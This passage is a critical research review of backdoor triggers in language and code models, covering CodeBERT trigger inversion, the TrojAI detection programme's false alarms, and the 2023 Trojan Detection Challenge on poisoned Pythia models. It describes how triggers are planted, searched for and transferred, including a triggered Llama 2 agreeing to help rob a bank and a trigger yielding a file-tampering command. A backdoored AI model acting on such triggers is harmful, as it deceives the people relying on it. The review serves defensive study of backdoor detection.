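Chen and colleagues also found that, in CodeBERT's later layers, planted triggers shift the model's internal representations of code much more than natural triggers do. They measured the average distance a trigger moved these representations at each of the model's 12 layers. With a planted trigger, the distance stayed below 1.1 up to layer 7, jumped to 6.66 at layer 8 and reached 7.82 at the last layer. With a natural trigger, the distance rose slowly from 0.97 to 2.82. Plotted in two dimensions, code with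 planted triggers formed separate clusters, while code with natural triggers stayed mixed with ordinary code.

This could help an investigator work out where a candidate trigger came from. But the planted triggers worked on nearly every input and the natural ones on fewer than four in ten, so the weaker effect may explain the smaller distance. A fairer test would compare triggers with equal success rates.

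### Transfer between code models

Chen and colleagues searched for triggers on two models and tested them on a third fine-tuned on the same data. They also took triggers from a model fine-tuned on Python and tested them on one of the same architecture fine-tuned on Java. In both cases the triggers generally kept part of their effect, and sharing the fine-tuning data helped more than sharing the architecture.

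GPT-3.5's weights are not public, so Chen and colleagues trained a small model on 170,000 of its code summaries and searched that model for triggers instead. They found triggers that worked on the small model for three of four targets. Only one of these, for changing "open" to "close", worked on GPT-3.5, and it succeeded 12% of the time. They consider this a severe threat, which is hard to justify from one weak success in four attempts. Finding a model's triggers by searching another model trained on its outputs seems possible but unreliable.

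### Natural backdoors and universal adversarial perturbations

Chen and colleagues argue that natural backdoors differ in kind from universal adversarial perturbations, the image counterpart of universal adversarial triggers. They describe a perturbation as an artificial pattern that an optimiser constructs to exploit a model's sensitivity. They attribute a natural backdoor to features of the training data that the model has learned to use as shortcuts, so inversion reveals the backdoor but does not create it.

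But Chen and colleagues also find their triggers with an optimiser, and it minimises essentially the same expression as Wallace and colleagues' search. The method therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of trigger. Tao and colleagues instead point out that universal perturbations are limited to barely visible changes and have no particular target label. That distinction doesn't work for text, because universal adversarial triggers add visible words and aim at a chosen output. Tao and colleagues even list Wallace and colleagues' method as a way of inverting triggers. The claim that the two kinds of trigger are fundamentally different therefore depends on evidence that the triggers come from the data.

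Chen and colleagues looked for this evidence by counting tokens. For each token, they computed the share of its occurrences that go with the target, then how unusual this share is:

$$z = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the share for token *t*, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the shares over all tokens. Suppose that, on average, 5% of a token's occurrences are in functions whose description contains "read", with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A token with a share of 47% would have a *z* of 10.5. Chen and colleagues call a token biased if its *z* is above 3.

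All six triggers listed for code search and summarisation contain at least one biased token. Removing the biased token "filename" from a search trigger moved the altered code from 31% to 41% of the way down the search results, while removing other tokens generally made little difference. This is good evidence that the biased tokens cause much of the triggers' effect.

These triggers are much weaker evidence of a spurious correlation, because the biased tokens mostly repeat the target. The trigger with "filename" targets queries that contain "file". The trigger for changing "write" to "read" in a summary contains "Read" twice and "READ" once, and the one for "close" contains "close" and "Close". A function with "close" in its name often does close something, so the name is a legitimate clue for summarising it. Chen and colleagues say that features justified by the task are not natural backdoors,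 though they admit that the boundary isn't always clear. By that standard, many of these triggers are borderline at best, much like "sucks lifeless lifeless" in a film review.

Word counts were enough to predict working triggers in SNLI, but they did not predict them here. The five most biased tokens worked much less well than the inverted triggers and only slightly better than five random tokens. The optimiser evidently uses something that the counts don't capture, perhaps combinations of tokens that affect the model especially strongly.

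Chen and colleagues report no such counts for defect detection, where the triggers were strongest. One trigger for this task, "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", made CodeBERT classify a vulnerable function as safe. Of its five parts, "Choice" never occurs in the dataset, and "Token" and "Operation" occur in at most 0.03% of the samples. They call the trigger "an adversarially crafted pattern", the same description they give the other category.

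They also conclude that the data matters more than the training procedure, but they tested the two on different tasks. To test the procedure, they fine-tuned CodeBERT again for defect detection, changing one of seven settings at a time, such as the learning rate or the number of epochs. The old triggers still succeeded about 40% of the time, so they were not an accident of one training run. But all the runs began from the same pretrained CodeBERT, so the weakness could come from that model instead of the fine-tuning data. Their evidence supports their summary of findings, which calls dataset bias one possible cause, but not their conclusion, which calls it the primary one.

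Transfer between models doesn't distinguish natural backdoors from universal adversarial triggers either. Natural backdoors transfer between models trained on the same data, but so do some universal adversarial triggers, such as Wallace and colleagues' SNLI words. As with the SNLI words, nobody retrained a model on data without the correlation between trigger and output to see whether the natural backdoor stops working. For text and code, it seems best to treat "natural backdoor" and "universal adversarial trigger" as names for overlapping sets of triggers.

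### Defences and ScanNBT

Chen and colleagues tested five defences designed for planted backdoors. Two remove suspicious samples from the training data, one changes the training loss to make the model fit individual patterns less closely, and one strips suspicious tokens from the input. None of these four worked consistently, as one would expect if there are no poisoned samples to remove. Some made matters worse; the changed loss raised the triggers' success rate on CodeBERT's defect detector from 37.7% to 47.1%.

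The fifth defence, unlearning, fine-tunes the model on examples that contain the trigger but have the correct answer. It cut the average success rate to 3.0% in defect detection, 3.5% in summarisation and 1.7% in repair, and accuracy hardly changed. However, Chen and colleagues tested the repaired models with the same triggers they had used for unlearning. They acknowledge that triggers the scanner missed could still work.

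Tao and colleagues retrained an image model to resist patch triggers, then tested it more strictly by searching the retrained model for new triggers. The best success rate for patches fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell by two points. Triggers covering half of the picture still worked every time.

Unlearning works only on triggers that someone has found, so Chen and colleagues developed ScanNBT to find more. EliBadCode keeps improving one trigger, so its results are mostly variations on the same tokens. When the success rate has not improved for ten steps, ScanNBT saves the best trigger and starts again from a random one, excluding the tokens of all saved triggers from the search.

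On CodeBERT, ScanNBT found much more varied triggers than EliBadCode. For one of the two defect detection targets, the share of distinct tokens among all trigger tokens rose from 0.21 to 0.93, though much of this increase comes directly from excluding the earlier tokens. The triggers were only slightly stronger, with an average success rate of 22.0% in defect detection compared with EliBadCode's 20.9%, and the running time was similar.

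Restarting the search could also reduce false alarms and misses. An investigator could compare the listed triggers, which would share no tokens, and suspect one that was far stronger than the rest. Chen and colleagues ran ScanNBT only on clean models to list their triggers, and did not use it to judge whether a model is backdoored. They therefore did not measure its false alarm rate or test whether a planted trigger would stand out in its list.

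## The TrojAI programme: clean models that at least half the teams flagged

Neither Tao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured how often detectors flag clean models. The evaluators of the US programme TrojAI were better placed to measure this because they trained their own clean models and had detectors from several competing teams. According to the programme's final report, published in February 2026, false alarms were a major issue throughout. The evaluators also investigated whether natural triggers caused them.

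### How the contest worked

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, wanted software that detects backdoors quickly, accurately and robustly before anyone deploys a model. According to IARPA's leaflet *TrojAI SlickSheet* (2024), the programme concentrated on finished models because securing the whole training process, including any earlier model that the developers adapted, is often impractical.

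IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* names ARM Inc., the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton Labs and SRI International as the main competitors. Outside researchers could also submit detectors. NIST ran the leaderboard, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) analysed the clean models that detectors tended to flag.

In each round, the evaluators trained a new collection of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues) gives the example of a backdoored traffic-sign classifier whose training data includes a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, all labelled as speed limit signs. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally large language models.

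The evaluators published part of each collection so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest secret. The first round had 1,000 published models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. Teams could submit a detector about every twelve hours, and NIST ran it on the test models on its own machines, without a network connection. This stopped teams from studying the test models by hand. They could still raise their scores by trying many versions, so the evaluators used the holdout models to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the test models.

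To reduce false alarms, the evaluators aimed for high accuracy, because a clean model that keeps confusing two classes looks much like a backdoored one. They also used adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool by training it on inputs altered to fool it. Teams still had to build filters to remove false alarms, which were often misclassification errors, according to the final report. Models on the internet are often trained less carefully, so detectors might raise even more false alarms on them.

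### Scoring by cross-entropy

A detector in TrojAI returned a probability that the model was backdoored. The evaluators originally scored these probabilities by cross-entropy:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of models, *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if model *i* is backdoored and 0 if it is clean, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the detector's probability. Lower scores are better. For a clean model, a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.6 gives 0.92 and 0.99 gives 4.61. A probability of 1 gives an infinite loss.

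At a threshold of 0.5, assigning a clean model a backdoor probability of 0.6 or 0.99 produces the same false alarm, but the cross-entropy loss is five times as large at 0.99. Teams learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without correcting any verdicts. A low cross-entropy therefore reflects caution as well as accuracy, which is one reason TrojAI later made ROC-AUC its main measure.

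### Results by round

The table shows the ROC-AUC of two weight-analysis methods in some of the later rounds. One was a linear classifier trained on the weights themselves, and the other used summary statistics of the weights. The last column gives the best result from any other method, as reported by the team that developed the linear classifier.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier | Weight statistics | Best other result |
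|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | 0.72 | – |

The best detectors separated clean and backdoored models well in most rounds, but the same method could be nearly perfect in one round and close to guessing in another. In round 18, the weight-statistics method had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 from answering 0.5 every time. Its ROC-AUC of 0.72 was still better than chance, but some of its predictions were confident and wrong.

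A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms. The exact rate depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two normal curves of equal width, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 that caught 90% of backdoored models would also flag about 2% of clean ones. At the same detection rate, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 would flag about 15% of clean models, and one with a ROC-AUC of 0.75 would flag about 63%.

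The first round with large language models, in April 2024, produced four perfect scores, but its test set had only 12 models. If six of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags a third of clean models would have had a 9% chance of flagging none of them.

The planted triggers in that round were also unusually easy to find. The evaluators had trained the models to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the models memorised the phrase. If the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", the model would complete "mercury" with the other two words, which rarely follow it in ordinary text. The evaluators then switched to behaviours that vary with the user's question, such as the invented advertisements. One TrojAI team developed BAIT, a scanner for large language models.

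### Selecting the natural vulnerability candidates

APL first tried to identify which models were easy or hard for detectors to classify, but soon focused on clean models that many detectors misclassified. These seemed the most likely to have natural vulnerabilities, the evaluators' term for weaknesses that nobody planted.

For each round, APL took each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy and left out teams whose best submission was too poor. For every clean model, it then calculated the share of the remaining teams that had classified the model correctly at a threshold of 0.5. APL called the model a natural vulnerability candidate if this share was 50% or less. It did not look for triggers when selecting candidates.

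The table gives the counts for the test sets of the first 12 rounds and the percentages calculated from them. The final report does not list the tasks next to these counts, but the test set sizes show which round each count belongs to. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the public record of the round 8 test data, confirms that the models in that round answered questions about a text.

| Round | Task | Clean models | Candidates | Share |
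|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 50 | 7 | 14.0% |
| 2 | Image classification | 72 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | Image classification | 144 | 11 | 7.6% |
| 4 | Image classification | 144 | 6 | 4.2% |
| **5 (language)** | Sentiment classification | 252 | 36 | 14.3% |
| **6 (language)** | Sentiment classification | 240 | 16 | 6.7% |
| **7 (language)** | Finding names in text | 192 | 8 | 4.2% |
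| **8 (language)** | Question answering | 180 | 7 | 3.9% |
| **9 (language)** | All three language tasks | 216 | 22 | 10.2% |
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 8 | 11.1% |
| 11 | Image classification | 108 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 12 | Malware detection in PDF files | 60 | 2 | 3.3% |

Across the five language rounds, 89 of 1,080 clean models (8.2%) were candidates, versus 37 of 650 (5.7%) in the other rounds. This difference is small compared with the variation among the language rounds. For example, rounds 5 and 6 had the same task, but the share of candidates was twice as high in round 5. The counts therefore do not show that language models are especially prone to false alarms.

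### What the counts reveal about false alarm rates

The 14.3% in round 5 combines the verdicts of several detectors, so it is not any one detector's false alarm rate. A single detector may have flagged far more of the clean models, or far fewer, and a different set of teams may have flagged each candidate.

The counts put limits on the average false alarm rate of the detectors that APL included. At least half of these detectors flagged each of the 36 candidates, which made up 14.3% of the clean models in round 5, so their average rate in that round was at least about 7%. The upper limit depends on the number of teams, which the final report does not give alongside the counts. If there were four, the average rate was at most 36%, which it would reach if all four flagged every candidate and exactly one flagged each of the other 216 clean models.

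If few teams qualified, a model needed very few false alarms to become a candidate. When the evaluators tested combinations of detectors, only two teams had eligible detectors in round 6. If that round's 16 candidates came from the same two teams' results, one false alarm was enough for each.

Chance alone could also produce many candidates. If four detectors each flag 17% of clean models and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two will flag any given clean model about 14% of the time, even if no model has a special weakness. That is roughly the share in round 5. The example is too simple, though, because detectors that use similar methods probably share some mistakes.

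The counts may also be too low. APL used each team's best submission, and teams had improved their submissions using scores on the same hidden test models. Their detectors would presumably have made more mistakes on new models.

The final report gives individual detectors' results mainly as ROC-AUC and cross-entropy. NIST's records should be enough to calculate each detector's false alarm rate at any threshold, but the published summaries are not.

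### What the candidates had in common

If the candidates were just bad luck, they should resemble the other clean models. APL tested this by checking each setting used to train the models, such as the architecture, the dataset or the strength of adversarial training:

1. Take the values of one setting for all candidates in a round.
2. Draw 10,000 random groups of the same size from the round's models.
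3. Measure how far the candidates' values are from those of each random group, and take the average.
4. Measure in the same way how far each random group is from all the others.
5. Call the setting significant if the candidates' average distance is larger than that of 95% of the random groups.

The distance for numerical settings was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

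$$D = \max_x \left|F_1(x) - F_2(x)\right|$$

*F*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) and *F*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) are the shares of each group with a value of at most *x*. Suppose the strength of adversarial training is either 4 or 8, and one of six candidates has the value 4, compared with three of six models in a random group. The distance is then |1/6 − 3/6|, or about 0.33. For settings without an order, such as the dataset, APL used the largest difference between the two groups in any category's share.

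In round 4, the only significant setting was the strength of adversarial training, and candidates most often had the highest level available. In round 5, strength was significant again, along with the method of adversarial training, the dataset and the model's final training loss. Half of the 36 candidates were trained on one dataset, Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. If the round's 11 datasets had been equally common, we would expect only about three candidates from each. Candidates in rounds 6 and 9 also tended to share a dataset.

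At the 95% threshold, about one setting in twenty would pass by chance, and APL tested many settings in each round. The link with adversarial training is more convincing because it appeared in more than one round. It is also surprising, since the evaluators had used adversarial training partly to make clean models easier to distinguish from backdoored ones.

Natural triggers do not obviously explain this link. When Tao and colleagues retrained an image model to resist patch triggers, the triggers became much weaker. If adversarial training had the same effect in TrojAI, the models that received the most should have had fewer natural triggers and caused fewer false alarms because of them. Strong adversarial training may instead change a model's weights and gradients so much that detectors misclassify it. This would fit APL's earlier finding that adversarial training also made backdoored models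 harder to detect.

APL offered two explanations for the role of the datasets. Some datasets may encourage natural vulnerabilities, or a model trained on an unusual dataset may look different from the models the teams had used to develop their detectors. A trigger search on the grocery classifiers should find strong natural triggers if the first explanation is right, but need not find any if the second is. APL did not run this test.

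APL noted that the trends did not appear in every round, and that many clean models with the same settings caused no trouble. It said more work would be needed to show a causal link, and even to determine whether the candidates have any natural vulnerabilities.

### Patches on traffic signs

The evaluators looked directly for natural triggers in round 11, where the models classified pictures of traffic signs. One type of planted trigger was a small coloured polygon on the sign, and teams mostly used trigger inversion to detect it. If clean models had patches that worked equally well, inversion could find them and raise false alarms.

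The evaluators rebuilt the program that produced the pictures, because some of its steps, such as adding rain or fog, blocked the gradients needed for the search. They then optimised patches to make a model misclassify many pictures in the same way. Patches on the background measured 48, 32 or 16 pixels across in a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Patches on the sign covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of its area, and only the smallest of these resembled the planted polygons. The evaluators attacked every model five times for each size and position, choosing a type of sign at random each time.

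Large patches worked on most models, probably because the models treated them as the main sign in the picture. The smallest background patches typically succeeded less than 20% of the time, though some did much better. On average, patches worked slightly better on clean models than on backdoored ones, but small patches on the sign reached very high success rates only on backdoored models.

Many of these very successful patches were planted triggers that the search had recovered by accident. Among the patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on backdoored models and attacked a sign with a planted trigger, 73% caused the same misclassification as that trigger, and most of those also looked similar to it. After the evaluators removed all patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, the success rates for clean and backdoored models were similar.

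A further test showed that the patches' content mattered. Plain black patches, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs were generally much less effective than optimised patches, especially when placed on the background. Black patches on the sign sometimes worked, perhaps because they covered part of it.

The evaluators concluded that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, and that they did not appear to interfere with the programme's metrics. Leaving aside recovered triggers, no small patch on a sign had a success rate above 80%, while the planted triggers worked nearly every time. (The final report's sentence on this seems to lack a "not", since it attributes the low success rates to the patches that shared a label with a planted trigger.)

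This is good evidence that a small patch with a success rate near 100% would have been suspicious in round 11. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the programme, because only one of round 11's 108 clean models was a natural vulnerability candidate. That left the evaluators little data for testing whether models with stronger natural patches caused more false alarms. They did not run a comparable search in language round 5, which had 36 candidates.

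The search may also have missed strong natural patches, because it tried only one random type of sign in each attack. A thorough scanner tries every combination of labels and keeps the best result. The models had also undergone adversarial training. The small patch that Tao and colleagues found on a downloaded PyTorch model exceeded 80%, so this limit does not hold for image models in general.

The gap between natural and planted triggers also depends on which backdoored models the evaluators included in the contest. They normally excluded models whose planted triggers were unreliable, but an attacker might be satisfied with a trigger that works occasionally. Another group of evaluators tested detectors on such models. In round 15, a question-answering round, the planted triggers in these models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, while the contest required more than 0.75. The median drop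 in the detectors' ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

The results for large language models were worse. The four detectors with perfect scores varied widely on 12 models with weaker triggers, and the worst did no better than guessing. Detectors can avoid flagging weak natural triggers by counting only very strong triggers, but they will then miss backdoors with weaker triggers like these.

### A score for spurious features

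The evaluators also developed a way to measure natural vulnerabilities that come from spurious features. They give the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs and has learned that sports fields usually belong to schools. If a military base had a football pitch, the model might label it a school, and an adversary could build a pitch to hide a base.

Their method compares how often a model makes mistakes on pictures of one class with and without some attribute that should not matter. Suppose it misclassifies *m* of *n* pictures with the attribute and *m′* of *n′* pictures without it. The score is the usual test statistic for a difference between two proportions:

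$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where *p* = *m*/*n*, *p′* = *m′*/*n′*, and *p*\* is the error rate over all the pictures. If the model misclassifies 30 of 100 pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning and 450 of 900 taken at other times, the score is about −3.8. The negative sign means fewer mistakes in that hour.

The evaluators tried this on a model that sorts satellite images into about 60 types of place with 67% accuracy, using the time of day, month, cloud cover and geographical zone as attributes. For military facilities, the score for the hour between eight and nine was −14.3. The evaluators call this a significant natural vulnerability.

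The score has two weaknesses as a measure of danger. It grows with the number of pictures, even if the model is no easier to fool. In the example above, ten times as many pictures with the same error rates would give −12.0. The evaluators also tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, which exaggerates the result.

An attribute such as the time of day is also very different from a trigger, because an attacker can't insert it into an existing picture, and the attribute changes how often the model makes mistakes without pushing it towards one answer. The evaluators planned to train models with different amounts of spurious correlation and check whether those with higher scores cause more false alarms. They left this to future work, so the score has not yet explained any detector's mistakes.

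### The chapter on large language models

The final report also has a chapter called "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", which notes that hardly anyone has studied natural trojans in language models. But the experiments are about planted triggers, and the methods do not include any search for natural ones.

The first experiment used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and the planted trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The researchers compared the model's attention when it received a request for help with robbing a bank, with and without the trigger. Attention scores show how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. For each token *j*, the researchers calculated its share of all the attention that tokens receive:

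$$s_j = \frac{1}{HL}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{a_j^{l,h}}{\sum_k a_k^{l,h}}$$

Llama 2 has *L* layers with *H* attention heads each, and *a<sub>j</sub><sup>l,h</sup>* is the average attention that token *j* receives in head *h* of layer *l* from itself and the tokens after it.

Without the trigger the model refused, and with it the model enthusiastically agreed. The trigger received a large share of the attention, which the researchers take as a sign that the answer depended on the trigger. This is weak evidence because they added up the attention to all seven tokens of "CalatheaOrnata", so the total would have been high even if the model had spread its attention evenly. They acknowledge this, but they didn't include a clean Llama 2 model to show how much attention the string would normally get. They also used only one request.

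The second experiment had a better design. It compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two versions that the evaluators had trained to answer condescendingly, one when the prompt contained "thick" and the other when it contained "seriously". The researchers gave all three models five prompts with each word. Each word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. The words and prompts were the same for all three, so planting the trigger probably caused the difference.

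Neither experiment shows how often clean language models have natural triggers, or whether such triggers also attract unusual attention. The researchers present their work as a first step that could lead to a similar analysis of natural trojans. Their conclusion that natural trojans are generally harder to detect than planted ones does not come from any measurement in the chapter.

Another experiment in the final report shows why a harmless control word is useful. The researchers studied two question-answering models, a clean one and one with the planted trigger "playfully". They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, to compare which features were active in texts with and without "playfully". In several layers, the difference was larger in the backdoored model than in the clean one, as one would expect if the autoencoders had found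 the backdoor. But the researchers got a similar result with "talkative", a word of about the same frequency that had no connection with the backdoor, so they could not conclude that they had found it.

### The claim that natural trojans are prevalent

According to the executive summary, TrojAI's test results highlight "the prevalence of 'natural' Trojans". Supporting this claim would require the share of clean models that have a natural trigger of some stated strength, which the final report does not give. APL counted models that detectors got wrong, without checking whether those models contained triggers. The patch experiment tested for triggers, but only in image models, and it did not estimate how common strong natural triggers are.

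The concluding chapter goes further and says that natural vulnerabilities and spurious correlations often led to false positives, and that TrojAI overcame this with statistical techniques and patch attacks. The evaluators' analysis supports neither statement. APL's statistics only identified settings that were more common among candidates, and the evaluators concluded from the patch experiment that natural vulnerabilities did not seem to affect the metrics. The explanation with the most direct support is that many false alarms were misclassification errors, since teams encountered these when they built their filters. The chapter's section on future research still lists the nature and prevalence of natural vulnerabilities as open questions.

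A trigger search on round 5 would be a much better test. If the 36 candidates had stronger natural triggers than the other 216 clean models, this would suggest natural triggers caused at least some of the false alarms. IARPA says the programme's datasets are available to all researchers, so someone outside the programme could run the search.

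## Competitions to recover a planted trigger

TrojAI's teams had to decide whether a model contained a backdoor. In two other contests, the organisers announced that they had poisoned every model and asked entrants to find the triggers. With no clean models, the organisers could not measure a false alarm rate. But they knew which strings they had planted, so the results show how often a search finds a string that works as a trigger but was not planted.

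### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 was part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its organisers fine-tuned two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and planted 1,000 triggers in each. Ten triggers led to each of 100 target strings. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which a sentence about investing in "magic leap" made the model produce a command that tampers with a system file. The command could do real damage if someone ran the model's output automatically on a computer.

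Entrants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of both the poisoned model and the original. For each of the other 80 targets, they submitted 20 guesses of 5 to 50 tokens. Straznickas and colleagues point out that a buyer examining a suspicious model would not know the harmful outputs or any of the triggers, and might not have the original model.

CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger one, but far fewer appeared in the final rankings. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri reports finishing 9th of 26 and 7th of 16.

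A trigger in this contest was a complete prompt that had to produce one exact string, not a universal trigger that works on many inputs. The results therefore apply most directly to scanners that look for a prompt that forces a particular output, and less to those that look for universal triggers.

### Recall and attack success

The contest ranked teams by the average of two scores, both based on BLEU. BLEU measures how similar a text is to a reference by the runs of words they share, usually up to four words long, and lowers the score if the text is shorter than the reference.

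Recall measures how closely the guesses resemble the planted triggers. For target *i*,

$$\text{Recall for target } i = \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p \in P_i} \max_{s \in S_i} \text{BLEU}(s, p)$$

Here *P<sub>i</sub>* is the set of planted triggers and *S<sub>i</sub>* is the set of submitted guesses. For each planted trigger, only the most similar guess counts, and the final score is the average over all targets.

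The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures whether the guesses work:

$$\text{REASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}(G_i, T_i)$$

*G<sub>i</sub>* is the model's output for a guess, *T<sub>i</sub>* is the target string and *N* is the number of guesses. A value near 1 means that almost every guess produced its target, but the score is not exactly the share of successful guesses because BLEU gives partial credit.

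Random guessing gets a recall well above zero. Suppose a planted trigger is "Explain the main causes of the war", and someone guesses "Explain the main benefits of regular exercise". The guess shares four of its seven words with the trigger, two of its six word pairs, one of its five runs of three words and none of its four runs of four. BLEU multiplies these shares and takes the fourth root, so the one zero would reduce the whole score to zero. Many programs avoid this by counting the missing run as half a match:

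$$\left(\frac{4}{7} \times \frac{2}{6} \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{0.5}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.26$$

The guess scores 0.26 although it has nothing to do with war. Recall also takes the best of 20 guesses, which raises the score expected by chance. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, estimate that random sentences in the style of the published triggers would have a recall of 14% to 17%. They do not say how the contest handled missing runs, but it presumably corrected for them, since otherwise most random guesses would score zero.

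### Nearly perfect success, recall no better than chance

The table shows Maloyan and colleagues' results for the smaller model. The figure for random sentences comes from Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). UAT is Wallace and colleagues' search for universal adversarial triggers, and GCG is a later gradient search of the same kind. The other three are also optimisation methods.

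| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 | – |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team found strings that produced the targets almost every time, and Maloyan and colleagues report that most participants came close to 100%. But according to Straznickas and colleagues, no team had a recall above 17%, and nobody identified the planted triggers. The thesis puts the winner's lead over random guessing at 0.027, using the lowest estimate for random sentences. With the highest estimate, there is no lead.

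Success rates depend heavily on the quality of the search. The winning team's version of GCG almost always worked, but the public version almost never did. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the contest for the smaller model, found that better settings alone cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17 on one graphics processor.

### More than a thousand working strings that nobody planted

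Each team submitted 1,600 strings, 20 guesses for each of 80 targets. The winner's success rate was 0.987, so well over a thousand of its strings must have produced their targets, and judging by recall, almost none of these were planted triggers. They were also not all variations on a few strings, since Maloyan and colleagues describe a filter that dropped guesses too similar to ones already chosen for the same target. A typical target therefore had at least about as many unplanted triggers as planted ones, and probably far more, since the teams stopped at the number of guesses the rules asked for.

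Counting makes this less surprising. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, there are roughly 10²³⁵ possible inputs of 50 tokens but only about 10⁷⁰ possible outputs of 15 tokens, so on average an enormous number of inputs must lead to each output. A particular output could still have few or none, because a model tends to produce sensible text. The thesis also attributes the gap between the two scores to the huge number of possible triggers.

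However, the contest does not show that a clean model would have as many of these strings. The organisers had trained the models to produce the targets, which may have made the targets easier to reach from other inputs too. Two observations support this. Suri noticed that a search for one target often made the model produce other planted targets. Straznickas and colleagues found that a search went much faster if it started from a planted trigger for an unrelated target, and sometimes needed only one to three steps. They suspect that training had somehow connected the planted triggers inside the model.

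Neither Maloyan and colleagues nor Straznickas and colleagues report running the same search for the same targets on the original Pythia model, although entrants had its weights. If the search took much longer or failed there, most of the unplanted strings would be side effects of the poisoning. If it succeeded about as often, they would be natural triggers in the full sense, and a scanner that accepted any prompt forcing a suspicious output would also flag the clean model.

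### Attempts to single out the planted triggers

Recall made up half of each team's score, so teams had a strong incentive to tell planted triggers from other strings that worked. One idea was that a planted trigger should be unusually strong. Suri noticed that the model gave the targets very high probabilities after the published triggers, so he kept searching after finding enough working strings and, for each target, submitted the 20 that gave it the highest probability. This raised his recall from about 13 to 16, still in the range of random guessing, and slightly lowered his success rate.

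The idea fails if unplanted strings can be just as strong, and Straznickas and colleagues found that they often were. They started their search at planted triggers and checked whether it could find a better string nearby. If it couldn't, the trigger was a local optimum. Only about 33% of the planted triggers were local optima in the final version of the smaller model, and 5.5% in the practice version that the organisers had released. In the final version, fifty search steps from a planted trigger reduced the loss by about 30%, enough to raise the target's probability from 37% to about 50%, for example.

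The final models were harder to search because the organisers had used a form of adversarial training to make unplanted triggers rarer. The higher share of local optima shows that this had some effect, but plenty of unplanted triggers evidently remained. According to Straznickas and colleagues, the adversarial training also stopped them from working out from the model's internals what the organisers had done to it.

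Teams also changed the quantity that the search optimises, hoping to favour the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues tried several objectives, and none isolated the planted triggers. Straznickas and colleagues had no success either. The teams could test each idea on 200 known planted triggers, so their repeated failure is fairly good evidence that strength alone does not distinguish planted triggers in these models. Other evidence, such as a trigger's effect on the model's internal activity, might still distinguish them.

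### Larger models

Maloyan concludes in the thesis that current methods for recovering triggers are unsuitable for auditing models. The contest supports this for auditors who need the exact trigger. But an auditor may only need to know whether a model has a backdoor, and Straznickas and colleagues think detecting one is probably much easier. The contest did not test detection, since every entrant knew that the model was poisoned.

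Maloyan also conjectures that the gap between success and recall grows with the number of parameters, because a larger model has more ways to encode triggers that look like normal behaviour. He has not tested this, as his experiments used only the smaller Pythia model. The opposite is also plausible, since a larger model might learn the planted triggers more precisely and respond less to other strings.

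The contest's two scores could hardly settle the question. Straznickas and colleagues had success rates of 97% and 98% in the final rankings for the two model sizes, and no team exceeded 17% recall. With success near its maximum and recall at chance level, the gap between them could hardly widen. A better test would plant triggers in models of several sizes and compare how many of those triggers are local optima, or how long a search takes to find other working strings.

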